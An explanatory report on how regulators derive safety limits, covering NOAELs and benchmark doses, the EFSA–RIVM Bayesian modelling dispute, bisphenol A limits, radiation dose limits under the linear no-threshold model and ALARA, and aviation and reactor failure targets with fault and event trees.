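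Martin and colleagues are right that a factor of 100 is not a worst case. Their main point is that nobody can tell whether it is generally too small, because regulators have not agreed on how many people the limit should protect. Any calculation that combines the factors as probabilities also depends on the distributions the analyst assumes. At most, the data show that 100 is about right for many chemicals, larger than necessary for some and too small for others.

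### Why small experiments give high NOAELs

The factor of 100 multiplies whatever is wrong with the NOAEL itself. Crump illustrated the main flaw with two imaginary experiments on liver fat in rats. In both, untreated rats average 15.1 grams and treated rats 18.4, with a standard deviation of 10. A common test divides the difference by its standard error. With 100 rats in each group this gives

3.3 / (10 × √(2/100)) ≈ 2.3

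and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2 percent of the time. (Crump printed 3.3 for this result, apparently by mistake.) With 25 rats in each group the same formula gives 1.2, and chance would produce such a gap about 25 percent of the time. The larger study finds an effect at this dose, while the smaller one may declare the same dose a NOAEL.

The problem is worse for effects that an animal either has or does not have. Suppose that a birth defect never occurs in untreated animals and that a certain dose causes it in 10 percent of treated ones. With Fisher's exact test and the customary 5 percent cutoff, the chance of missing the effect depends heavily on the number of animals:

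| Animals per group | Affected animals needed for a significant result | Chance of missing the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 99.8 percent |
| 20 | 5 | 96 percent |
| 50 | 6 | 62 percent |
| 100 | 6 | 6 percent |

A company that wants a high limit therefore has a reason to use few animals. Crump called this "topsy-turvy", because a larger study gives better evidence of safety and should justify a higher limit. Regulators responded by setting minimum group sizes, and many laboratories then used exactly the minimum.

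Using the NOAEL also wastes information, because it has to be one of the doses the laboratory happened to choose and doesn't reflect how steeply harm rises at higher doses.

### One data set, two limits

Crump proposed the benchmark dose as a remedy, and one of Crump's data sets shows how the two methods compare. Researchers counted abnormal rat fetuses at four doses and found none among 167 at dose 0, none among 132 at dose 5, one among 138 at dose 10, and 14 among 81 at dose 20.

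A single abnormal fetus among 138 could easily be due to chance, but 14 among 81 could not. The no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) is therefore 10, and dividing it by 100 gives a limit of 0.10.

The benchmark method starts by fitting a curve to all four groups. One of the shapes that Crump suggested is the Weibull curve, which for an effect that never occurs without the chemical is:

P(d) = 1 − exp(−(d/s)^k)

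Here P(d) is the share of fetuses affected at dose d, s stretches the curve along the dose axis, and k sets how steep it is. The best fit has s = 28.3 and k = 4.8.

The next step is to choose how much extra harm should count, which toxicologists call the benchmark response. Crump defined extra risk as

[P(d) − P(0)] / [1 − P(0)]

This is the share of animals harmed by the dose among those that would otherwise have been unaffected. If half of the untreated animals already have the condition, an extra risk of 10 percent means a rise from 50 to 55 percent. In the fetus data the background is zero, so the benchmark dose is simply the dose at which the curve reaches 10 percent:

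d = 28.3 × (−ln 0.9)^(1/4.8) ≈ 17.7

The last step is to find the lower bound on the benchmark dose. The analyst tries smaller and smaller values, refits the curve each time, and stops when the fit becomes too poor to be plausible at the 95 percent level. For these data that happens at about 15.9. The limit is then 15.9 / 100 ≈ 0.16, because More and colleagues advise applying the same uncertainty factors to a benchmark dose as to a NOAEL.

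The benchmark limit is looser here, because the NOAEL had to be either 10 or 20 and the truth seems to lie between them. The results change if the experiment is a tenth of the size. Rounding to whole animals leaves one abnormal fetus among 8 at the highest dose and none in the other groups. That single case is not statistically significant, so the NOAEL rises to 20:

| | Full experiment | One-tenth size |
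|---|---|---|
| NOAEL | 10 | 20 |
| Limit from the NOAEL | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Lower bound on the benchmark dose | 15.9 | 12.9 |
| Limit from the benchmark dose | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Discarding nine tenths of the data doubles one limit and lowers the other by about a fifth. Only the direction of each change matters here, since no sensible assessor would set a limit from one abnormal fetus. Both lower bounds are also somewhat too high, because the calculation treats every fetus as independent, although fetuses in the same litter tend to have similar outcomes.

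Regulators still have to choose the benchmark response. For measurements such as organ weight, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) long used a change of 5 percent as a default, while the US Environmental Protection Agency prefers a change defined by how much untreated animals vary. *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework*, from the British government's advisory Committee on Toxicity (COT), discusses both approaches. It notes that one attraction of 5 percent is that the resulting lower bound is on average close to the NOAEL from the same data. This helps continuity with NOAEL-based assessments, but it does not show that a 5 percent change is harmless. EFSA now wants the benchmark response to reflect biological relevance.

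### The argument over EFSA's Bayesian method

The Weibull curve is only one of many that would fit the fetus data, and another might give a different lower bound. Aerts and colleagues (2026) explain in *A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination* that an analyst who chooses only the best-fitting curve treats it as if it were known to be true, which can make the resulting bounds too optimistic. Model averaging avoids this by fitting many curves and giving more weight to those the data support.

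EFSA recommended model averaging in 2017 and switched to a Bayesian version in 2022. This version combines 16 models and starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. The prior can determine the result when there are few data, and it has very little influence once there are plenty.

The Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM), which had developed PROAST, the software behind EFSA's previous tool, found that the old and new tools sometimes gave very different lower bounds for the same data. In June 2023 it asked for a formal procedure that European food law provides for scientific disagreements. According to EFSA's minutes of the resulting meeting (2023), RIVM accepted Bayesian statistics but objected to how EFSA had built its models.

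Much of the numerical disagreement comes from k, which sets the steepness of the curve in the Weibull example. When k is below 1, the curve rises almost vertically from dose zero, and the lower bound can fall close to zero. EFSA's prior gives such values a probability of only 15 percent. RIVM replied that this assumes doses should be compared by subtraction. Toxicologists compare them by ratio, so that going from 1 to 2 milligrams is like going from 10 to 20, and on that scale k = 1 has no special significance.

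EFSA answered with a simulation in which the true benchmark dose was known. PROAST's interval missed the true value in 40 percent of 1,000 simulated experiments, while EFSA's interval always contained it. This is a serious failure for PROAST, but EFSA chose the example. An interval designed to contain the true value 90 percent of the time should sometimes miss it, so EFSA's result suggests that its intervals were wider than necessary in this case, or that its prior happened to suit the simulated data.

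RIVM also showed that changing a measurement from centimeters to millimeters, which should make no difference, could shift the benchmark dose by as much as a factor of 50 in one of the 16 models. The averaged result stayed the same. EFSA's experts later acknowledged that two of the models depend slightly on the unit, but found the effect on the lower bound no larger than the random variation between repeated runs.

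When data are too poor for a benchmark dose, EFSA allows a NOAEL in a few extreme cases, such as when no tested dose has any effect. RIVM considers this unjustified, because data that cannot support a benchmark dose cannot support a NOAEL either. Crump's rat data support RIVM's view, since poor data are what make a NOAEL too high.

The formal procedure ended without agreement on the science. In June 2024 both institutions approved the minutes and agreed that publishing them would close the procedure. At a meeting in February 2025 they settled some practical points, according to EFSA's minutes of its *Working Group meeting on Benchmark Dose Modelling* (2025). EFSA would write a manual on choosing priors, rewrite its models in terms of biologically meaningful quantities, and have users check how much the results depend on the assumptions.

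Slob and colleagues (2025) continued the argument in a journal paper, *The use of canonical dose-response models for benchmark dose analysis*. They argued for using a smaller family of models whose parameters always mean the same thing, and for assuming that animals' responses follow a log-normal distribution. Cortiñas Abrahantes, Solazzo and colleagues (2025) replied for EFSA's working group in December, in *Letter to the Editor*. They had tested 3,755 sets of organ weights and found that 22.6 percent did not fit a log-normal distribution, compared with the 5 percent expected if the assumption always held. But 27.5 percent did not fit a normal distribution, EFSA's alternative, and 17.2 percent fitted neither. These figures are a good argument against relying only on the log-normal distribution, but they do not show how much the choice of distribution changes an exposure limit.

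The matter is also unsettled outside the two institutions. COT worries that increasingly complex software could become a "black box". In April 2026, the Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI), a nonprofit research organization, held a webinar on harmonizing the methods. Differences in methods, tools and concepts still limit consistency between regulators, according to HESI's *Benchmark Dose Modelling for Risk Assessment* (2026).

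### Bisphenol A

Bisphenol A is used in hard plastics and in the coatings inside food cans, and small amounts get into food. In 2015 EFSA set a temporary limit of 4 micrograms (4,000 nanograms) per kilogram of body weight per day. In April 2023 it replaced this with 0.2 nanograms, a 20,000-fold cut. In the same month the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) proposed 200 nanograms, a thousand times EFSA's new limit.

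A 2026 statement by COT lays out each calculation. The doses here are in micrograms per kilogram per day:

| | EFSA 2015 | EFSA 2023 | BfR 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Kidney weight in mice | Immune cells in mice | Sperm count in rats |
| Lower bound on the benchmark dose | 8,960 | 0.53 | 26 |
| Multiplier to convert to a human dose | 0.068 | 0.0155 | 0.2 to 1.55 |
| Equivalent human dose | 609 | 0.0082 | 5.2 to 40 |
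| Uncertainty factor | 150 | 50 | No fixed factor |
| Limit | 4 | 0.0002 | 0.2 |

The change of endpoint explains nearly all of EFSA's cut. It lowered the starting dose by a factor of about 17,000. The new conversion lowered the result by another factor of 4.4, while the smaller uncertainty factor raised it by a factor of 3. Together, these changes lowered the limit by a factor of about 25,000, or 20,000 when the limits are rounded.

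EFSA and BfR differ mainly because BfR's starting dose is 49 times higher and its multiplier is 13 to 100 times higher. The uncertainty factors explain little or none of the gap. BfR combined a probability distribution for each uncertainty and took the low end of the result, which for this study ran from 0.14 to 39 micrograms. Going from the equivalent human dose to 0.14 micrograms amounts to dividing by between 37 and 290, so on most assumptions BfR was stricter than EFSA at this step. COT attributes the gap to the conversion and to the difference between fixed and probabilistic methods, but its figures suggest that the endpoint mattered much more than the statistical method.

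#### Immune cells or sperm

EFSA's endpoint was the percentage of Th17 cells, immune cells involved in inflammation, in the offspring of mice that drank bisphenol A during pregnancy and nursing. It chose a benchmark response of 40 percent because the number of these cells varies widely among healthy people. EFSA acknowledged that nobody had shown that an increase in these cells directly causes an inflammatory response, but argued that an increase is a warning of possible harm because the cells play a part in diseases such as psoriasis and asthma.

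BfR and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) both rejected this endpoint. In *Bisphenol A in everyday products*, BfR points out that the healthy mice with more Th17 cells showed no sign of illness. It also cites a two-year American study that examined rats for more than 530 possible immune effects and found nothing harmful, even at 25 million nanograms per kilogram per day. Researchers have reported the Th17 effect only in mice.

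BfR also criticized the key experiment because the researchers kept the mice in polycarbonate cages, which can release bisphenol A, and did not test the feed for it. The animals' true doses were therefore probably higher than the recorded ones, and even the control group was exposed to the chemical. This is a serious weakness because the lowest recorded dose was only 0.475 micrograms per kilogram.

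*European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* (2023), a journal commentary, notes that EFSA followed a protocol fixed in advance and included studies whether or not they followed official test guidelines. This guards against picking convenient evidence. But the protocol also only counted studies from certain years, and COT and BfR both objected that EFSA had left out relevant work.

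The sperm evidence behind the German limit is not very solid either. BfR relied on two rat studies. In one, researchers gave rats 2, 20 or 200 micrograms per kilogram for 60 days and saw a significant fall in sperm count only at 200. In the other, the fall appeared at 500 but not at 50. The FDA compared these with two studies that found no effect on sperm, which it judged methodologically strong. It kept its NOAEL of 5,000 micrograms per kilogram, which it compares directly with people's exposure. Dividing that NOAEL by the classic safety factor of 100 would give a limit of 50 micrograms per kilogram, 250,000 times EFSA's.

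Kortenkamp, who co-wrote the 2013 review of uncertainty factors, has also criticized the German assessment. In a 2022 review, he and his colleagues concluded that neither EFSA nor BfR had accurately assessed the evidence on semen quality. COT considered their review and did not change its view.

#### Converting mice to people

In the conversion step, all three calculations applied Renwick's scheme by replacing the default factor for absorption differences between species with measurements of bisphenol A in the blood. Under EFSA's 2023 multiplier of 0.0155, a person would need only about one sixty-fifth of the mouse's dose, per kilogram of body weight, to have the same exposure in the blood.

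EFSA and BfR used the same human data but different mouse studies. According to BfR, the study EFSA chose had only one or two animals for its measurements and followed them for an hour after the dose, while two other studies followed enough animals for 24 hours. BfR estimates that this choice alone made EFSA's limit 10 to 100 times too low. The criticism seems sound, but BfR's calculation also has a weakness, because it applied a conversion measured in mice to a sperm effect measured in rats.

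In its draft opinion, EFSA put the equivalent human dose at 0.93 nanograms and divided it by an uncertainty factor of 25, for a limit of 0.04 nanograms. In the final version, it raised the dose to 8.2 nanograms and doubled the uncertainty factor, so the limit rose fivefold even though the endpoint stayed the same.

#### Which limit is better supported

BfR's limit has the better evidence, mainly because a fall in sperm count is clearly harmful, while a change in the proportion of immune cells may not be. The classic method also gives about the same limit as the benchmark dose method. In the 60-day rat study, the NOAEL was 20 micrograms per kilogram and the benchmark dose was 26, and dividing each by 100 gives 0.2 and 0.26. This agreement is partly luck, but it shows that the modern statistics did not cause the difference between the German limit and EFSA's.

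In June 2026 COT adopted the German figure for the United Kingdom, calling it "highly, but not excessively, conservative". In December 2024 the European Union had already adopted a ban on bisphenol A in materials that touch food, with an 18-month phase-out period.

The choice of limit determines how many adults count as overexposed. Using older data, BfR estimates that adults take in about 130 to 410 nanograms per kilogram per day, excluding exposure from thermal paper, which the EU has since restricted. BfR adds that this estimate may be two to four times too high. All of these adults are within EFSA's 2015 limit, but some may exceed the German limit, and practically all exceed EFSA's 2023 limit by a factor of hundreds or more.

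## Studies of exposed populations behind radiation dose limits

Regulators can base radiation limits on human data instead of converting doses from mice, because atomic bombs, medical treatment and nuclear work have exposed many people to doses that researchers can estimate. But the clearest evidence comes from doses far above the annual limits, so regulators have to decide what to assume about the effects of small doses.

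The gray (Gy) measures the energy radiation deposits per kilogram of tissue. The sievert (Sv) adjusts this for the type of radiation and, in whole-body figures, for the sensitivity of each organ. For gamma rays and X-rays, one gray to the whole body is about one sievert. Natural sources give most people roughly 2 to 3 millisieverts (mSv) a year.

Most countries base their limits on the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists. ICRP aims to prevent tissue damage altogether and to keep the risk of cancer acceptably low. Burns, cataracts and other tissue damage occur when radiation harms many cells at once, and they get worse as the dose rises. Cancer can start from a single altered cell, and a higher dose makes it more likely but not more severe.

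### The lens of the eye

For tissue damage, ICRP starts from an effect threshold, which Stewart, Akleyev and colleagues (2012) define in *ICRP Statement on Tissue Reactions* as the dose at which 1 percent of people develop the effect. This is a benchmark dose with a response of 1 percent, so some people may be harmed at lower doses.

Until 2011, ICRP put the threshold for cataracts at 5 Gy for a single exposure and above 8 Gy for one spread over many sessions, according to the International Radiation Protection Association (IRPA, 2013). ICRP now uses 0.5 Gy for both. Stewart and colleagues explain that the older studies followed people for too short a time, since cataracts take longer to appear after smaller doses. Those studies also used methods that missed early changes in the lens and included few people with doses below a few gray.

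The confidence intervals around the new estimates include zero, so there may be no threshold. A toxicologist who uses the lower confidence bound as the point of departure could not calculate a limit from these estimates. ICRP used the central estimate and acknowledged the uncertainty.

ICRP then cut its recommended limit for workers' eyes from 150 to 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2013) put the new limit into its safety standards in 2011. The new limit is the same as ICRP's whole-body limit, and no simple calculation derives it from the cataract threshold. Over forty years, exposure at the old limit would add up to 6 Gy, which was below the old threshold for spread-out exposure, while exposure at the new limit would add up to 0.8 Gy, which is above the new threshold. ICRP relies on employers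 to keep actual doses well under the limit.

The endpoint is also less clear than it seems, because most of the evidence on exposure over many years concerns slight clouding of the lens rather than cataracts that impair vision.

The United States still allows a dose of 150 mSv a year to the eye. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors and radioactive materials, defended this limit in a July 2026 proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*. The NRC called the new findings preliminary and pointed out that its annual limit is less than half of ICRP's new threshold. But that threshold is for the total dose over all years. A worker at the US limit would pass the threshold of 0.5 Gy during the fourth year, and Stewart and colleagues found no sign that the threshold is higher when the dose builds up over years. The National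 Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), which advises on US policy under a charter from Congress, has recommended a limit of 50 mSv a year.

### The linear no-threshold model

For cancer, regulators assume that the extra risk is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero. This is the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. Researchers often write it as:

death rate = baseline rate × (1 + βD)

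Here D is the dose and β is the excess relative rate, the proportional increase per gray. If β is 0.5, a dose of 1 Gy raises the cancer death rate by 50 percent and a dose of 0.01 Gy raises it by 0.5 percent.

The main evidence for the slope is the Life Span Study of survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Researchers have followed about 120,000 people since 1950, including some who were outside the cities when the bombs fell. They estimated each survivor's dose from where the person was and what shielded them from the explosion. Above about 100 milligrays (mGy), deaths from solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and related tissues) rise in proportion to dose. At lower doses, ICRP acknowledges in a passage quoted by the NRC, chance variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect.

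The argument for extending the line to lower doses is partly physical. Radiation passes through the body as separate tracks. At low doses most cells receive one track or none, so halving the dose halves the number of cells hit but does not change what happens inside each cell that is hit. If a single track can occasionally start a cancer, the risk should be proportional to the dose. NRC staff argued in 2012 that a threshold could exist only if cells repaired the damage perfectly at low doses, or if a single track could not cause harm.

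ICRP reduces the survivors' slope before applying it to low doses. The bombs delivered their radiation almost instantly, and most radiobiologists expected the same dose to do less harm when spread over years. In 1990 ICRP therefore divided the risk at high doses, about 10 percent per sievert, by 2 to get about 5 percent per sievert at low doses. Unlike a toxicologist's uncertainty factor, this division loosens the limit, because it applies to the risk rather than the dose.

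The survivors differ from workers in other ways. Healthy people were probably more likely to survive the bombings, but conscription had already taken many healthy adults out of both cities.

### What the nuclear workers add

The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) tests the assumption about slow exposure directly. In *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (2023), Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues combined records of 309,932 nuclear workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The workers had worn radiation badges, and the researchers corrected the recorded doses for known faults in the older badges. They searched death registries and other records, some dating back to 1944, and found 103,553 deaths, 28,089 of them from solid cancers.

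The analysis compared workers of the same country, sex, age, generation and social class who had received different doses. It also adjusted for length of employment. At each point in time, it counted only doses received at least ten years earlier, because a solid cancer takes years to develop and kill.

The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52 percent per gray, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 27 to 77 percent. An earlier analysis had found 32 percent for male bomb survivors exposed between the ages of 20 and 60. The two results are statistically compatible, but they do not support the idea that slow exposure is half as dangerous as rapid exposure.

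Richardson and colleagues repeated the calculation using only the lower part of the dose range:

| Cumulative doses included | Increase in death rate per Gy | 90 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52 percent | 27 to 77 |
| 0 to 200 mGy | 97 percent | 55 to 139 |
| 0 to 100 mGy | 112 percent | 45 to 180 |
| 0 to 50 mGy | 138 percent | 20 to 260 |
| 0 to 20 mGy | 130 percent | −133 to 406 |

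The slope seems to get steeper at low doses, though the intervals are wide and overlap. The extra risk at these doses is still small. With a slope of 138 percent per gray, a dose of 50 mGy raises the death rate by about 7 percent.

Smoking is the obvious alternative explanation, because the records do not show who smoked. The researchers checked whether deaths from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes and low doses of radiation are not known to cause, also rose with dose. They found an increase of 12 percent per gray, but the interval runs from −43 to 68, so this does not rule out a bias as large as the radiation effect. As a better check, they left out a broad group of cancers related to smoking. The estimate stayed at 52 percent, but its interval widened to between 10 and 99 because only 8,889 deaths remained.

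The date of hiring made more difference. The increase was only 20 percent per gray, and might have been zero, for workers hired before 1958, but it was 122 percent for later recruits. The later figure is probably more reliable because badges improved over the years. The overall estimate of 52 percent averages two groups whose results differ sixfold, so its confidence interval understates the uncertainty.

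### From a slope to an annual limit

To set a limit, ICRP needs the chance that a dose will eventually kill someone, not the percentage increase in a death rate. It reaffirmed its estimate of that chance, about 5 percent per sievert, in *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection*. Its annual limits are 20 mSv for workers, averaged over five years, and 1 mSv for the public.

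A worker who received the full 20 mSv every year for 40 years would accumulate 0.8 Sv. The added risk of a fatal cancer would be:

0.8 × 5 percent = 4 percent

or one in 25. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, according to figures that the NRC cites, so this worker's risk would rise to about 24 percent. A member of the public who received 1 mSv a year for 80 years would have an added risk of 0.4 percent, or one in 250.

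A four percent risk is high for a safety limit, and ICRP did not describe it as safe. In its 1990 recommendations, it compared several possible limits for someone exposed every year from age 18 to 65. At 50 mSv a year, its limit until then, the chance of a fatal radiation-induced cancer was 8.6 percent, up from 2.9 percent under the 1977 risk estimates. At 20 mSv a year, the new estimate was 3.6 percent, with an average loss of about half a year of life. ICRP also considered when the deaths would occur, since radiation cancers mostly appear late in life and shorten victims' lives by about 13 years on average.

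ICRP concluded that a working-life total of about 1 Sv was the most it could call tolerable, and only if workers rarely came near it. The new evidence about the survivors had roughly tripled the estimated risk from a given dose, and lowering the limit brought the risk for a worker exposed at the limit back close to its 1977 level. ICRP chose 1 mSv for the public partly because natural background radiation, excluding radon, is about that large and varies by a similar amount from place to place.

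The condition that few workers come near the limit has largely been met. The average INWORKS worker received 17.7 mGy over a career, less than the ICRP allows in one year. At 5 percent per sievert, that dose adds a risk of about 0.09 percent, or one in 1,100.

The United States did not adopt the lower limit. In 1991 the NRC kept 50 mSv a year, citing its regulatory experience, and in 2012 its commissioners rejected a staff recommendation to work toward a reduction. A worker exposed at the US limit for forty years would receive 2 Sv and face a 10 percent risk. The NRC says it chose the limit so that radiation workers would face roughly the same risk of death as workers in other industries. The risks can be similar only at typical doses, because a single year at 50 mSv carries a risk of 0.25 percent, higher than the yearly risk of a fatal accident in almost any job.

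If the INWORKS slope is right, all of these risk estimates may be too low. A 52 percent increase per gray on a baseline of 20 percent is about 10 percentage points, twice ICRP's coefficient. This conversion is crude because it ignores other causes of death and how radiation risk changes with age, but it suggests that ICRP should reconsider dividing the survivors' risk by 2.

### Could small doses be harmless?

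Cells repair damaged DNA, destroy many of the cells they cannot repair, and may become more resistant after a small dose. The NRC accepts that such responses complicate a straight-line relationship between dose and risk. Some researchers go further and argue that low doses are beneficial, an idea called hormesis. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* cites several studies that found less cancer where natural radiation is higher.

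That review also gives good reasons to doubt them. Places with high natural radiation are often at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. People in Misasa, a Japanese spa town known for its radioactive radon gas, had low cancer death rates in one study. But when researchers later compared residents according to the radon in their own homes, they found no difference.

Studies of workers provide better evidence for a lower slope. Haylock, Gillies and colleagues followed 167,003 British radiation workers in *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* (2018) and found that cancer deaths rose by 28 percent per sievert, about half the INWORKS figure. The slope for workers at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant, was three to four times lower than that of INWORKS, according to Richardson and colleagues, who add that the early doses there are very uncertain. Neither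 result is evidence of a threshold, because a line with a lower slope still passes through zero.

Testing for a threshold directly would take an enormous study. Suppose that researchers follow two equal groups until everyone has died, that 200 in every 1,000 unexposed people die of cancer, and that ICRP's 5 percent per sievert is correct. To have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result, they would need groups of these sizes:

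| Dose to each exposed person | Cancer deaths per 1,000 exposed people | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Sv | 250 | About 1,100 |
| 100 mSv | 205 | About 100,000 |
| 10 mSv | 200.5 | About 10 million |

Detecting the effect of a dose ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many people. INWORKS needed fewer because some of its workers had received several hundred milligrays, which is also why its results are so imprecise below 20 mGy.

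Even a study of ten million people might not settle whether 10 mSv of radiation increases cancer deaths. If smoking raises a person's chance of dying of cancer by 10 percentage points, a group in which 20.5 percent smoke will have the same excess of deaths over a group in which 20 percent smoke as 10 mSv would produce. Adding more people to the study would reduce random error but would not remove this bias.

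A threshold below 10 or 20 mSv therefore remains possible, but it would have little bearing on the limit for workers. *Issues in Interpreting Epidemiologic Studies* (2020), an analysis of low-dose data that the NRC cites, concluded that any threshold is no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of what US workers may receive in a year. A threshold would matter more for the public limit, but only if it applied to each year's dose separately. If it applied to the lifetime total, nearly everyone would exceed it in early childhood from natural radiation alone.

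The linear no-threshold (LNT) model is the best available assumption for setting limits at the doses workers are allowed to receive. At much smaller doses it is a reasonable guess, and nobody can check the number of deaths it predicts when a tiny risk is multiplied by millions of people.

### ALARA and the American proposal

If every dose carries some risk, there is reason to reduce exposure even below the limit. ICRP recommended in 1950 that people reduce exposures "to the lowest possible level". By 1959 this had become "as low as practicable", and later "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. In an editorial published with the report by Stewart and colleagues, Christopher Clement and Jacques Lochard of ICRP explain that the commission developed the principle in the 1970s to reconcile caution about low doses with keeping useful activities viable.

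"Reasonably" can be defined numerically. Suppose a society will spend $10 million to prevent one death. At a 5 percent risk of death per sievert, preventing a total of 1 Sv across a group is worth $500,000. A shield that spares 50 workers 10 mSv each prevents 0.5 Sv, so it would be reasonable at $100,000 but not at $1 million.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider the linear no-threshold (LNT) model and the "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) principle, and to consider "determinate radiation limits", meaning fixed doses below which no further precautions are necessary. In the order, he criticized the current model as lacking a "sound scientific basis", the American Institute of Physics reported.

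The NRC's proposed rule of July 2026 does not support that criticism. In it, the NRC says that scientific evidence does not currently support a fixed threshold for cancer and that the linear model remains the most appropriate available. The main limits would stay at 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public. The NRC would remove ALARA from its regulations and replace it with a "graded approach" that requires licensees to take stricter precautions as doses pass set levels below the limit. It would also let workers exceed some annual limits if their total dose over several years stays within bounds, and let facilities apply for higher public limits case by case.

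These changes were still proposals on September 1, 2026. The comment period had closed the day before, and the NRC expected to publish the final rule on February 17, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The Energy Department, which regulates its own sites, has already stopped using ALARA, as McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*.

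The proposal rests on a different weighing of costs, not on new data about cancer. The NRC argues that ALARA is too subjective, that inspectors may enforce it inconsistently, and that companies often spend far more to avoid a given dose than the NRC's own published value justifies. When it rejected three petitions to abandon LNT in 2021, which included a proposal to double the worker limit, it said that ALARA required only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. It still considers that description accurate, but now says that practice has drifted from it.

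The complaint about subjectivity has some force, and a clearer stopping point for dose reduction would help. NCRP has for years treated an annual dose of 0.01 mSv as negligible, and NCRP (2025) told the NRC that it was ready to re-examine the figure. Such a floor would free companies from having to reduce trivial doses while keeping their duty to reduce larger ones.

Dropping the duty altogether is harder to reconcile with keeping the limits. In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that the NRC confirmed the science behind LNT while weakening the protection built on it. ICRP judged 20 mSv a year tolerable only on the understanding that workers would rarely come near it, and the US limit is 50 mSv. The NRC replies that its limits are protective by themselves and that it expects existing practices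 to continue. Companies could keep their current programs, but the rule would no longer require them to look for reasonable reductions at every dose.

The America First Policy Institute's *Comments Supporting Replacement of ALARA and Further Review of Radiation Dose Limits* (2026) support the change and also call on the NRC to re-examine both the dose limits and LNT.

The NRC estimates that the rule would save industry and regulators a total of about $10.5 million a year. At $500,000 per sievert, an extra 21 Sv a year summed across all exposed people would cancel that saving, which is only 1 additional millisievert a year for each of 21,000 workers. The economic case for the rule depends largely on benefits that the NRC expects but has not quantified, such as faster licensing of new reactors.

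## Failure calculations and accident records behind reactor and aircraft targets

Radiation limits start from counts of cancers among people who received different doses. Reactor meltdowns and airliner control failures are too rare to study this way, and researchers would not cause them deliberately because each one can harm many people. Engineers instead use past accidents to help set a maximum acceptable rate for such disasters. To estimate whether a design meets that target, they collect failure data on parts such as pumps, valves and sensors and combine the data in a model. Some researchers now use this method to estimate risks from AI.

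### One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours

American and European rules require any failure that would crash an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the number to the British regulators who certified Concorde.

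In the 1960s those regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that failures in aircraft systems caused roughly 10 percent of them, and reasoned that Concorde's systems should do no worse. That gave a target of one accident per ten million hours for all system failures together. But nobody could check that total without analyzing every hazard on the aircraft, which the regulators considered impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 failure conditions that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share:

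10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The European guidance, *Advisory Material Joint*, contains the same derivation. Sofema Aviation Services (2024), a training company whose text closely follows that guidance, writes that regulators assumed the figure of 100 "arbitrarily".

Only the accident rate comes from accident records, and it is a round number. The premise that new aircraft may be as dangerous as existing ones, but no more so, is the decision about acceptable risk.

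In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that a failure condition exactly at the limit of one occurrence per billion hours has about a 10 percent chance of occurring at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, there would be about ten such accidents on average.

The FAA does not treat the number as a goal for accident rates. It has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed with them have had an acceptable safety record. Besides meeting the number, a design must not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure. The FAA also does not accept a favorable calculation about a failure if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

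The figure has since spread to aircraft it wasn't derived for. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European regulators plan to apply it to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. If an air taxi has only 20 catastrophic failure conditions, the same limit per condition allows one accident per 50 million hours, which is five times stricter than the airliner total.

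### Fault trees and event trees

To show that a design meets such a target, engineers often draw a fault tree. They start with the disaster and work backward to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. If the failures in a combination are independent, they multiply the probabilities of those failures to get the combination's probability, then add the probabilities of all the combinations.

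One of the FAA's examples involves a flight of 2.5 hours. A component fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Its backup fails at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, but nobody notices until a check that takes place every 1,000 hours. The chance of losing both is then:

(10⁻⁷ × 2.5) × (4 × 10⁻⁶ × 1,000) = 10⁻⁹ per flight

The example has seven such combinations, and their probabilities add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The total just meets the target, but the design still fails because the backup could be not working on as many as one flight in 250, and the FAA limits the probability of a hidden failure of this kind to one in 1,000. Another rule limits the probability of the remaining failure once a hidden one has occurred. Both rules reduce the danger of flying for long when one more failure would cause a crash.

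An event tree runs in the other direction, from an initial mishap through the safeguards that might stop it. Suppose that a reactor loses outside electricity once in 20 years, that each of its two emergency generators fails to start 2 percent of the time, and that workers fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten. These numbers are invented. The chance of core damage by this route is:

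0.05 × (0.02 × 0.02) × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year

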